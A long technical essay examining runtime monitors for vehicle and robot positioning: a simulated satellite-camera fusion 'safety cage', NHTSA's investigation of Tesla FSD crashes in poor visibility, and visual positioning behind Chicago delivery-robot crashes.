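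They then looked for quantities that would reveal these faults and wrote four cut-off rules:

| Condition | Time window | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Protection level reaches a threshold based on road width | 3 seconds | Block the satellite engine |
| Images too dark | 3 seconds | Switch to a neural network better suited to the dark |
| Image from either camera frozen | 2 seconds | Block the camera engine |
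| Either camera unresponsive | 10 seconds | Block the camera engine |

The team wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and a program called NuRV checks them while the car drives. This gives good assurance that the cage applies each rule as written, but not that the rules are the right ones. The researchers say that engineers still lack a method for choosing them.

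The frozen-image rule shows why hard cut-offs are necessary. If both cameras freeze, each new pair of images is identical to the last. The camera engine would find plenty of distinctive points and calculate that the car had stopped, so its quality figures would look excellent. Only a check for unchanging images would catch the fault. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels 27 metres in the two seconds the rule allows.

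The road-width rule is a loose form of alert limit. On a two-lane road 7 metres wide, a threshold equal to the width would accept a protection level of 6 metres, more than ten times Reid and colleagues' freeway limit of 0.57 metres. The rule can therefore help establish that the car is on the right road, but not that it is in the right lane. For a sidewalk robot, the rule would be too strict. A threshold of 1.5 metres, the width of a narrow footway, would probably block the satellite engine for most of a trip downtown, leaving the robot with a camera estimate that drifts.

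### How the weights change

Between full trust and a block, the cage adjusts each weight with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − c)))

The weight is one half when x equals c. A width setting, α, fixes the range over which the weight goes from almost zero to almost one, and that range determines the steepness k. For the satellite engine, x is a ratio with a minus sign:

x = −(current protection level) / (mean protection level over the last 20 steps)

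Gomez and colleagues set c to −1.5 and α to 1.3, so the range runs from −2.15 to −0.85. If "almost" means within 0.01 of zero or one, k is ln(99)/0.65, or about 7.1. When the protection level equals its recent mean, x is −1 and the weight is 1/(1 + e^(−7.1 × 0.5)), or 0.97. For a receiver whose protection level has averaged 2 metres, the weights are:

| Current protection level | Ratio to recent mean | Weight |
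|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 2.5 m | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| 3.0 m | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 m | 1.75 | 0.15 |
| 4.3 m | 2.15 | 0.01 |

The researchers used a ratio because, in early experiments, the protection level was far too pessimistic at the start of a drive, so they relied on its trend until it settled. A ratio also adapts to different streets without a new setting for each.

The drawback is that the weight barely falls when the protection level grows slowly, because the recent mean rises with it. If the protection level starts at 1 metre and grows by 2% at every step, the ratio settles at about 1.2 and the weight stays close to 0.9. After 100 steps the protection level is 7.2 metres, but the satellite engine still has nearly all its influence. The weight would fall to one half only if the growth approached 5% per step.

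A sudden deterioration triggers the relative check only temporarily. If the protection level jumps from 2 metres to 5 and stays there, the weight drops almost to zero at once. The ratio then falls as the larger values fill the 20-step window. The weight recovers to one half after nine steps and to 0.97 after twenty, although the satellite position is no better than it was just after the jump.

The absolute cut-off limits both problems because its threshold doesn't depend on recent values. With a 7-metre threshold, it would block the slowly deteriorating receiver after 99 steps. It wouldn't act on the receiver that jumped to 5 metres, and neither check would then stop the filter from using a position that could be a whole lane off. A developer could close this gap by adding a second weight that falls as the protection level, in metres, approaches the alert limit for the current manoeuvre.

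The camera engine's weight is the lowest of three scores, so one bad sign is enough to reduce it. The cage compares each quantity with its average over the last ten steps:

- The number of distinctive points. The score is one half when the count falls to 50% of its recent average, and almost zero at 25%.
- The time taken to find those points. The score is one half when this reaches three times its recent average.
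- The engine's own stated uncertainty about its position. A sharp rise lowers the score.

The first of these has the same weakness as the satellite ratio, because gradually thickening fog also lowers the recent average. A high count can also be misleading. When a bus fills the view and pulls away, the software finds plenty of distinctive points but may mistake the bus's movement for the car's.

All three scores also come from the component that the cage is supposed to check. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, note that designers typically prohibit a runtime monitor from using outputs of the neural network it checks, because the network's errors could carry over into the monitor. They derive formal conditions under which a monitor can use such outputs without losing its safety guarantee. Gomez and colleagues offer no such proof, so a safety case would have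 to treat the camera weight as evidence of quality rather than an independent check.

### Results from 360 simulated drives

The team tested the design in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A program called VIVAS generated 360 scenarios by combining maps, city locations, weather, routes and faults. The routes passed through forests, tunnels and areas with tall buildings. Each scenario contained one injected fault, either a limit on the number of satellites the receiver could use or a black or frozen image from one or both cameras.

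The researchers compared the cage with each engine alone and with "fixed weights", the same fusion filter with the cage switched off. They measured the distance between the estimated and true positions throughout each drive, then calculated the root-mean-square (RMS) and median errors. The RMS error squares the distances before averaging, so a few large errors can dominate it. The median error describes a typical moment and is unaffected by the size of the worst errors.

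| Error in metres | With cage | Fixed weights | Satellite only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS error, median scenario | 4.86 | 6.10 | 20.14 | 16.24 |
| RMS error, mean of all scenarios | 8.51 | 23.39 | 62.73 | 68.32 |
| RMS error, worst scenario | 83.77 | 660.28 | 3,139.90 | 1,094.30 |
| Median error, median scenario | 1.51 | 1.57 | 1.68 | 7.18 |
| Median error, worst scenario | 74.95 | 22.91 | 291.17 | 912.08 |

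Most of the improvement over a single engine comes from fusion. In the median scenario, fusion with fixed weights cut the satellite engine's RMS error from 20.14 metres to 6.10, and the cage cut it further to 4.86. At typical moments the cage made almost no difference (1.51 metres compared with 1.57), as it should, since a supervisor has little to correct while both sources are working. Its main benefit was in the bad scenarios, which is why it reduced the mean RMS error by almost two thirds.

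The last row shows an exception. In one scenario the cage's position was at least 75 metres off for half the drive, whereas the median error with fixed weights never exceeded 23 metres in any scenario. The cage therefore increased the median error in that scenario by at least 52 metres. It may have blocked a mediocre satellite position for a long time while the camera estimate drifted. A developer should investigate this case before relying on the averages, because the cage may make positions worse on a whole class of streets.

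The team also measured errors in the car's movement over short distances, which matter for smooth steering. Cameras alone did best, with an RMS error of 0.42 metres in the median scenario, compared with 0.89 for the cage and 5.40 for satellites alone. Correcting a drifting estimate with an absolute position makes the estimate jump, which Gomez and colleagues describe as an inherent trade-off. The cage still left a number of large short-distance errors during faults. They suggest that better detection of camera faults might reduce these errors.

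The project also tested the neural networks separately, using simulated images of the same places in different weather and traffic. ESA's *Final Presentation*, the team's slides from June 2026, reports that when the networks matched a point between the left and right cameras, 85% of the height errors were below one pixel. When they matched the same view under different light or weather, 60% of errors were below three pixels. Tests like these suit a safety case because the correct answer follows from geometry, so nobody has to label the images by hand.

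### How much the evidence supports

The results suggest that, in simulation, the cage usually reduces large position errors when satellites disappear or a camera fails, but they don't show that the car stays in its lane. Even the typical error of 1.51 metres is more than twice Reid and colleagues' freeway limit, though the comparison is rough because their limit counts only sideways error.

The tests also favoured the design in two ways. First, the researchers chose the settings by hand, including the centre and width of each sigmoid, and tuned them on some of the scenarios they later used for evaluation. Second, the injected faults closely match the cage's rules. A frozen camera triggers the frozen-image rule, and a shortage of satellites raises the protection level. A stronger test would use settings fixed in advance and faults chosen by people who hadn't seen the rules.

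*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) offers one way to address faults that nobody listed. It combines a function monitor, which checks whether a vehicle behaves correctly, with an anomaly monitor, which looks for scenes unlike those in development and testing. VAIPOSA's rules do little to detect such scenes. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), gaps like this exist because separate research communities developed different kinds of monitor, each of which covers only some of the risks.

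The simulated satellite signals were more realistic than CARLA's standard ones, which only add noise to the true position. The simulator drew a straight line from the car to each satellite and weakened the signal if a tree or building was in the way, but this method doesn't reproduce reflections off glass towers.

Each scenario had only one injected fault, but surroundings can affect both engines at once. A tunnel, for example, blocks satellite signals and darkens the images. The project's slides include a drive with a camera fault inside a tunnel. The error grew when both engines failed, although the cage still reduced it. An inertial sensor would help most in such places, and the team plans to add one, along with wheel measurements.

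The slides also describe the cage's problems with alarms more openly than the paper does. The cage caught most position errors but often raised alarms when nothing was wrong, and it didn't distinguish warnings from severe alarms. A false alarm that briefly lowers a weight does little harm, but one that stops the car in traffic is dangerous, so each alarm sent to the vehicle's controller would need to indicate whether it is a warning or severe.

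ESA's slides rate the design at technology readiness level 4 of 9, which means it works in a laboratory. They list two missing safety figures: the time between a fault and its alarm, and a protection level for the fused position. Without that protection level, a car can't check its final position estimate against an alert limit, even though the satellite engine has its own protection level.

Two other papers address parts of this problem. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) calculates protection levels for combined satellite and inertial sensors, and allows for faults in a single satellite or a whole constellation. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) adapts the satellite method to cameras that help aircraft land. The software can check its measurements against the runway's known edges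 and corners, whereas VAIPOSA's cameras work without a map.

### Whether the cage would react to a false signal

Gomez and colleagues say their simplified satellite model could represent spoofing, but the only satellite fault they injected was a shortage of satellites, which resembles jamming or a blocked sky rather than spoofing.

It seems that a consistent false signal could leave all the monitored quantities normal. The number of satellites need not fall. The protection level depends on satellite geometry and expected noise, so it can stay small if the false measurements agree with one another. The camera engine's points, timing and stated uncertainty don't depend on satellites. The paper also mentions a check that the position is on a road, though this check isn't among the cut-off rules. It could catch a large sideways error, but not an error that shifts the reported position along the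 same road or onto a parallel one.

In *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, Park, Lee and Son (2026) examined 607 million position reports that aircraft broadcast over Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026. While an official warning about unreliable GPS was in force around Incheon, they confirmed 3,065 reports in which an aircraft's position departed from its own track. More than 99% of these reports still had a high integrity indicator, a category based on the receiver's protection level (*GNSS interference detection methodology utilising ADS-B NACp indicator and GPS almanac data*).

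This category is too coarse to settle the question for cars. The US aviation rules in the eCFR, the online federal code, set the limit at 0.2 nautical miles, or 370 metres, so a protection level could rise from 5 metres to 300 without leaving the high category. VAIPOSA's road-width rule would easily detect that rise. Park and colleagues also had no independent measurements to confirm what caused each anomaly. In *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025*, Lo, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that jamming may accompany spoofing, and list changes in the integrity indicator as a possible sign of an attack. The cage might therefore react to the jamming, but if the receiver then settled on a consistent false signal, the protection level would fall back below its recent mean and the weight would return to almost one.

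The cage can even make an attack more effective because it evaluates the two engines separately. When it correctly lowers the camera's weight, the filter relies more on the satellite position, which is the condition that FusionRipper exploited.

The cage could check positions better by comparing the distance and direction travelled according to the satellites with the movement measured by the cameras, and lowering the satellite weight when they disagree. The design already has the information to do this, but none of its listed rules does. The check would easily catch a sudden jump, but it could miss a slow drift that falls within the camera engine's own error. If that error were 1% of the distance travelled, a false position could move by about a metre for every 100 metres driven without being detected. The check would also miss a position that was already wrong at start-up.

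*Protection Levels Against Spoofing Using Dual Antennas* (Blanch, Lo and colleagues, 2025) includes spoofing in the protection level itself. The method uses two antennas a known distance apart, because signals from a single false source tend to give both the same position. It calculates how large an error could remain undetected for each possible set of satellites whose signals are falsified. The researchers believe their earlier version was the first rigorous attempt to evaluate integrity under spoofing. In data from a Norwegian test event in September 2024, the detection test caught every large error caused by spoofing. The calculation assumes a single spoofing transmitter, and the antennas were about 20 metres apart, which is feasible on an airliner but not on a car or a delivery robot. A vehicle developer would have to show that the method still gives a useful bound with antennas only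 a metre or two apart.

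## A monitor that missed its own blindness: Tesla's reduced-visibility crashes

VAIPOSA's rules for dark and frozen images have run only in a simulator. Tesla has had a monitor with a similar purpose in customers' cars since 2021. It is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes, relying only on cameras to detect the road ahead. The monitor is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and then warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether it fails to do so, after nine crashes, one of them fatal.

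FSD is a driver-assistance system, so a person has to watch the road throughout and take over when necessary. Robotaxis and delivery robots don't have that human fallback, which limits what these crashes can show about them. But they also have to detect that their cameras have become unreliable, with enough distance left to respond. The crashes involve undetected obstacles rather than false positions, although a machine that locates itself by camera depends on the same kind of images.

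### From the 2021 change to the second investigation

Tesla's cars used to carry radar as well as cameras. Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the agency's preliminary investigation (PE24031). As part of that change, Tesla developed the monitor, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update.

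The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, when a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. That October, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE24031) that listed four crashes. In March 2026, with nine crashes listed, it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002) covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

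The alleged defect became narrower between 2024 and 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions", which could cover almost any driving error in fog. The 2026 wording describes the monitor's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". A safety case would claim separately that the monitor detects the impairment and that the driver gets the warning in time to act.

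In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's system either didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't publish separate counts for missed conditions and late alerts. Engineers would need those counts because a more sensitive threshold might fix a late alert, but a monitor needs different inputs to detect a condition that barely changes its current ones.

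Tesla analysed whether its update would have helped if the cars had already had it, and concluded that it may have affected three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. Nine crashes are too few for a reliable rate (the 95% confidence interval for three out of nine runs from about 7% to 70%), but the other six crashes are enough to refute a claim that the update solved the problem. When NHTSA (2026) opened EA26002, under the same title as the earlier investigation, it extended its concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated" and added six recent incidents for analysis. There may be more relevant crashes, because Tesla had trouble identifying them in its own data.

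Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system can't drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, as FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech* reports. In April 2025, the company said it had developed a "direct photon-counting" capability that eliminates the problem of glare. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it didn't know when the update to the monitor had gone out or which cars had it.

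NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. In July it sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due on 12 August (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, radar and software changes. No public reply, finding or recall appears to have followed by early December 2026. Tesla did issue a recall during an earlier engineering analysis of Autopilot, covering every model equipped with that system (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024).

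### A timing budget

NHTSA asked Tesla for four time intervals, for each type and severity of reduced visibility in which FSD hands control to the driver:

- from the moment the obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or disengage
- from first detection until any alert to the driver
- from the alert until the system disengages

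Together these make a timing budget, like the one for a delivery robot approaching a kerb. Tesla's figures aren't public, so the intervals below are illustrative. They assume a car travelling at 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres per second, whose driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The example also assumes that the steps happen one after another, though a real system could alert the driver before deciding to disengage.

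| Step | Time taken | Distance in this step | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust cloud comes into view | – | – | 0 m |
| System recognises reduced visibility | 2.0 s | 40 m | 40 m |
| System decides to hand over | 0.5 s | 10 m | 50 m |
| System alerts the driver | 0.5 s | 10 m | 60 m |
| Driver takes control and starts to brake | 2.5 s | 50 m | 110 m |
| Car stops | 3.3 s | 33 m | 143 m |

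Suppose the cloud begins 100 metres ahead and hides a truck stopped 20 metres inside it. The car enters the dust half a second before the driver starts to brake, so the driver takes over when a person can see least. With 10 metres left for braking, the car hits the truck at about 37 miles per hour.

If the system recognised the dust in half a second instead of two, the car would stop 7 metres short of the truck. It would also stop in time, with less than 3 metres to spare, if it began slowing gently at 2 metres per second squared as soon as it decided to hand over. Its speed would then be down to 31 miles per hour by the time the driver braked. NHTSA also requested a description of any braking or steering that FSD starts at or before disengagement.

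Automatic slowing is a hazard when the monitor is wrong. NHTSA has asked how Tesla reduced false detections and the needless braking they cause, and whether the changes led to more missed detections.

The driver's 2.5-second response time is the least dependable figure in the table. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA wants to see the studies behind that decision. If a quieter alert added one second to the driver's response, the car in the example would reach the truck before braking began. The figure also assumes the driver is watching the road. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes automation complacency, the tendency of drivers to become less vigilant when a system handles routine driving well.

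Tesla's messages may add to the complacency. The July letter lists 15 of them for the company to defend, including a post that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, had already warned in an email that a planned function could promote FSD to drowsy or otherwise impaired drivers (Topka, 2025). A safety case can't count on a prompt human response while the company encourages people to pay less attention.

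### What changes without a driver

On timing alone, a driverless car has an advantage over a car that must hand over to a person, because it doesn't have to alert a driver and wait for a reaction. In the example, it could start braking after 50 metres and, slowing at a moderate 4 metres per second squared, stop at the edge of the cloud.

A driverless car has no driver to notice the fog when its monitor doesn't. If drivers miss 40% of system failures, as Reid, Neish and Manning assumed, a driverless car's monitor has to miss 2.5 times fewer failures than a supervised car's monitor for the two cars to be equally safe.

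With FSD, the driver must decide whether conditions are suitable, though NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) suggested that drivers in the first four crashes may not have been aware that they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain. With a robotaxi, the operator and the car make that decision. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) asked Tesla whether its robotaxis would treat fog present at the start of a ride differently from fog that appears on the way. An operator can refuse a ride because of a weather report, which doesn't depend on the car's cameras. If the car meets a dust cloud halfway through the ride, it has to detect the problem and find somewhere safe to stop using cameras that the dust has impaired.

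Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a permanent steering wheel or pedals, entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* reports that the company's guide for emergency crews includes moderate rain, fog or snow among the car's operating conditions. If moderate fog is inside the operating domain and dense fog is outside it, the car must reliably tell them apart. In the 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla what its robotaxis would do on leaving their domain, how they would reach a minimal risk condition, and whether the company used a safety case. Tesla's answer to a follow-up email is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

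A monitor for a driverless car would be more useful if it estimated how far the cameras can detect an obstacle, instead of only raising an alarm. The car could then keep its speed *v* low enough to stop within that distance *d*:

v × t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here *t* is the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. With a one-second reaction and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car could travel at up to 37 miles per hour if it can detect obstacles at 40 metres, and up to 24 miles per hour if it can detect them only at 20 metres. This speed limit would let the car leave a foggy road slowly rather than stop in a live lane. But if the monitor reported 40 metres when the true distance was 20, the car could hit a stationary vehicle at about 35 miles per hour, so the distance estimate needs an error bound, as the position does.

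### Judging a camera by its own images

The July letter mentions two versions of Tesla's monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA requested their training data, including the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust. This suggests that the monitor is a classifier trained on camera images, so it would be judging the cameras from the images they produce.

Faults such as mud on a lens or a completely white image are easy to detect that way because they look nothing like a normal road. Haze is harder to detect because it removes contrast from distant objects first, so an empty road and a road with a grey truck hidden in the haze can produce almost the same image. The driving software then reports a clear road, and the monitor has little in the image to show that this is wrong. NHTSA hasn't said that this caused the Tesla crashes, but it would fit the cases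 in which FSD never detected the vehicle ahead.

A high detection rate in tests can hide this weakness. Suppose a car makes 1,000 approaches to a stopped vehicle in fog. The driving software misses the vehicle on 20 of them, and the monitor misses the fog on 50. The two failures would coincide about once if they were unrelated, but could coincide on all 20 if the same faint haze caused both. The monitor's detection rate is 95% in either case, but a shared cause could produce twenty times as many software failures that the monitor doesn't catch. The safety case should therefore report the monitor's detection rate on the approaches where the driving software failed.

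A monitor can still be useful when it shares sensors with the driving system. If the cameras have tracked a truck for several seconds and it disappears without leaving the lane, the disappearance is a sign of trouble. The monitor could use that sign in cases where FSD lost track of a vehicle, but not where FSD never detected one.

A detailed map offers another check. If the map shows a traffic light 80 metres ahead and the cameras don't detect it, visibility is below 80 metres, the position is wrong or the map is out of date. All three are good reasons to slow down. The check is weakest on a featureless road, where the map shows no landmarks for the cameras to detect.

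### How much photon counting could recover

The name suggests that Tesla's software works from the camera's raw light readings instead of a processed image. That could help a good deal with glare, because ordinary image processing may turn a bright area solid white even though the sensor recorded differences within it that may include the outline of a car. But if the sun saturates the sensor itself, there are no differences to recover.

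Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, is about glare. Fog and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera, and contrast falls exponentially with distance:

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−βd)

where β describes the density of the fog. Suppose a camera needs 5% of the original contrast to detect a truck, and in a certain fog it can do so at 50 metres. Software that needed only a tenth as much contrast would detect the truck at 88 metres. A car at 45 miles per hour, with a one-second reaction and firm braking, needs 53 metres to stop, so the better software would prevent this crash. In fog twice as dense, the distance falls to 44 metres and the car hits the truck.

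Better processing therefore lets the car drive safely in more conditions, but the car still has to detect when visibility is too poor. Better processing can also cause false alarms, because the monitor may still treat glare as dangerous when the driving software can handle it. Developers will then want to make the monitor less sensitive, which could cause it to miss more fog. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla changed its thresholds because of photon counting.

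The agency also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether photon counting would have improved detection. That assessment would be much better evidence than a general claim about glare, but it may be impossible for some crashes because recordings of processed images don't contain the raw readings the new software needs.

### Whether radar would have helped

Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and dust far better than light does and aren't affected by glare. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that Tesla should never have given up radar for this reason. The article claims the same advantage for lidar, which is too generous, since Saleh and colleagues list fog, heavy rain and snow among lidar's weaknesses.

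Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2021 that the cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. In messages published by Electrek's editor, he said the probability of safety would be higher with "pure vision". He conceded that combining cameras with high-resolution radar would be better still, but said no such radar existed when Tesla dropped radar. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) says such radars are now widely available.

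Musk's argument has some merit for older radars. They measure height poorly, so a bridge over the road can resemble a truck stopped on it, and many systems ignore stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges. Such a radar might well have missed the truck in the dust cloud. In a fused system, a noisy radar, like a satellite receiver, can also do harm if its stated uncertainty is too small.

But he objects to combining radar with the cameras for driving, and a monitor can use radar without doing that. Suppose radar repeatedly detects something moving 80 metres ahead where the cameras show an empty lane. Without identifying the object, the monitor can lower its estimate of how far ahead the cameras are reliable and slow the car, while the cameras still guide the steering. An occasional false reading from a bridge would then slow the car slightly instead of making it brake hard.

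Radar doesn't detect lane paint, so a car in dense fog could keep its distance from the vehicle ahead and still lose its place in the lane. A developer who adds radar would have to argue separately that the car can detect obstacles and that it can track its position. The developer would also have to test conditions that impair both radar and cameras, such as wet snow packed over the front of the car.

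During the preliminary investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Electrek considers it almost certain that the document contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss, but the contents aren't public and the title alone is weak evidence. NHTSA has requested the test records behind the document and Tesla's reduced-visibility validation work from before and after it removed radar. If the before and after tests covered similar conditions, they would be the best available evidence on whether removing radar made the cars less able to detect that their cameras had failed.

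## Sidewalk robots: camera positioning in street canyons and two broken bus shelters

Sidewalk robots use cameras to find their position and to detect what is in front of them. In March 2026, Coco Robotics announced that it would add a new camera positioning system to its fleet because satellite positioning works poorly among tall buildings. Within two weeks, a Serve robot and a Coco robot had each driven through the glass wall of a Chicago bus shelter. The crashes undermined the claims that several sensors back each other up and that a remote operator will catch what the robot misses. Arguments about position also rely on these claims.

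### Finding a position on a footway

Gizmodo reported that Brian McClendon told MIT Technology Review that a phone's position often drifts 50 metres among tall buildings. McClendon has a product to sell, as chief technology officer of Niantic Spatial, which supplies Coco's system. However, the worst tenth of the errors that Dubiner and colleagues measured in San Francisco were also about 50 metres. In the same experiment, motion sensors and a street map without satellites identified the correct sidewalk more often than satellites alone.

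Corrections from a reference station remove errors that the station and the robot share, such as atmospheric delays, but not errors caused by signals reflecting off a building next to the robot. *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (2026) compared corrected satellite positions with those from short-range radio tags. The radio positions were scattered around the true location, while the satellite positions were steady but well away from it.

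Blocked satellite signals can help locate a receiver. If a tall building stands on the north side of a street, a receiver next to it loses the low satellites to the north, while a receiver on the opposite sidewalk may still pick them up. Dubiner and colleagues describe using this difference to estimate a receiver's position across the width of the street, a method called shadow matching. It requires a good model of the buildings' heights.

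Footway maps are also poor. IBTimes Singapore's *Counting the Collisions* reports that American cities have little standard data on footway widths, kerb ramps and fixed objects such as bus shelters. The article is weak evidence because it gives no figures and garbles the date of one of the Chicago crashes, but the point is plausible. It also reports that Burleson, Texas, surveyed its footways for disabled access using robots, which worked three times as fast as human surveyors. Delivery robots could collect similar data as they work, but their sensors might leave glass walls out of the map.

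### Matching a camera image to a stored map

Visual positioning compares a robot's camera images with a stored model of the street:

1. People scan a place with phones or other cameras, and software builds a three-dimensional model from the images.
2. The mapmaker aligns the model with latitude and longitude.
3. The robot takes a picture, and the software searches for parts of the model that look similar.
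4. The software matches distinctive points, such as window corners, and calculates where the camera must be for those points to appear as they do in the picture.
5. The software combines successive results. Its confidence rises while they agree, and falls when they disagree or go out of date.

The Spotter system by Valls and Sanchez-Riera searches in a similar way. It first retrieves façades that look like the camera image, then checks whether the matched points fit together geometrically.

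Niantic Spatial has a collection of 30 billion images, including scans of landmarks, shopfronts and street corners that Pokémon GO players submitted, according to Gioino (2026) in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots*. Science News Explores' *Pokémon Go players helped build new maps of cities* explains that the scans show landmarks from many angles, in different weather and light. But players chose which landmarks to scan, so a famous statue may have thousands of images and an ordinary apartment door none. McClendon says the players' scans are high-quality training data that help the software use poorer images elsewhere.

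Niantic Spatial (2026) announced the partnership with Coco on 10 March. The companies want more accurate positioning in street canyons, at pick-up points and in places without a kerb ramp. Coco has roughly 1,000 robots. Its chief executive, Zach Rash, told Gioino that the work was "very early". Rash spoke mainly about convenience, since customers dislike it when a robot parks in the wrong place. A safety case would also need evidence about positioning at the kerb, where an error of the same size could put the robot in traffic.

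#### Whether the camera position is independent of satellites

Gioino writes that the system bypasses satellites entirely, but that is true of only part of it. Niantic Spatial describes three sources of position in its documentation for app developers:

| Source | What it needs | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fusion on the device | A satellite position and camera tracking | Coarse |
| Cloud positioning without a site map | A satellite position and a network connection | Coarse |
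| Matching to a site map | A processed map of the site | Precise |

The cloud service starts its search from the satellite position, so it isn't an independent check on that position. Jamming would also stop the service from providing new positions, because the device sends no request without a satellite position. Matching to a site map can be independent if the robot selects the map by name. If the robot requests all maps near its coordinates, a false position could give it the wrong set.

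In some regions, the first cloud response takes 60 seconds or longer. A robot moving at 5 miles per hour would travel 134 metres in 60 seconds while relying on its ordinary satellite position. This delay doesn't affect matching to a site map. Coco may not use the same configuration as apps do, since Niantic also offers versions that run on the device without a network. Coco's safety case would have to specify which position source the robot uses at each crossing and what it does when that source is unavailable.

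#### Accuracy and failure conditions

The published accuracy figures come from Niantic. In *Ground Truth*, a post on the company's site, Hayden (2026) claims near-centimetre precision in places that someone has already scanned. Hayden also promises a "reliable" position and heading, but gives no error in metres for this. Niantic Spatial's *Precise visual-based positioning anywhere in the world* reports errors within 0.5 metres and 0.5 degrees when devices on the ground matched their images to maps made by drones. The company adds that this is "not a universal accuracy guarantee". Neither company appears to have published results for Coco's robots.

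With an error of half a metre, a robot can still identify the correct sidewalk or choose between two crossings at a corner, but the error exceeds the illustrative limit of 0.30 metres on a footway 1.5 metres wide. The half-metre figure is also reported without a rate of wrong matches. If the software chose the wrong building in one match out of 1,000, a fleet of 1,000 robots, each relying on 40 matches a day, would get about 40 badly wrong positions a day.

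Even a correct match gives a wrong position if the map is wrong. If the mapmaker orients the model one degree off, positions 100 metres from its centre are off by 1.7 metres, while positions near the centre look fine. Niantic advises developers to check the alignment against satellite imagery, but warns that the imagery may be old and that rooftops may hide the ground. The camera's reported confidence wouldn't reveal this error, because the pictures still match the model.

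Hayden's post advertises robustness in "all conditions", but Niantic Spatial's guide to the same service lists fast movement, darkness, fog, dirty lenses and a poor internet connection as problems. Changed scenery is also a problem. Niantic Spatial says older camera methods fail when the surroundings, weather or lighting change, and presents its own machine-learning design as the solution. A developer should test that claim with scaffolding, fresh snow and repainted shopfronts.

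Niantic's list doesn't include repeated façades, although they can produce a close match to the wrong building. On a terrace of identical houses, the next few pictures may fit the same wrong position, which would raise the software's confidence in it. Glass towers make both satellite and camera positioning difficult because they reflect satellite signals, and the reflections a camera sees in them change with the light and traffic.

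### What happened in Chicago

A Serve robot named Nasir broke the glass of a bus shelter near North Racine and West Grand avenues, in West Town. A Coco robot broke another at North Avenue and Larrabee Street, in Old Town. Neither company reported any injuries.

The Coco crash happened on Tuesday, 24 March, but sources disagree about the date of the Serve crash. Popular Science and CBS News' *Second delivery robot crashes into bus shelter, this time in Old Town* date it to Monday, 23 March. However, Bayard Elfvin, whose construction company's security camera recorded the crash, told the Chicago Tribune that it happened on Sunday morning (republished in Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) also gives Sunday, 22 March, based on reporting from the time. Elfvin had the footage, so 22 March is almost certainly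 right. The Monday date may come from when videos of the crash spread online.

Sources also disagree about when the crashes happened. *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* (2026), a newspaper article republished by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory, puts Serve's crash at about 4 p.m. and Coco's at 8:30 a.m. That contradicts Elfvin, as well as CBS News and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1568* (2026), which both put Coco's crash at about 4 p.m. The article probably has the two times swapped. If so, its weather readings, cloudy and about 35 degrees Fahrenheit at both crashes, may be for the wrong hours. Reproducing the light conditions would require the robots' own logs.

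| | Serve | Coco |
|---|---|---|
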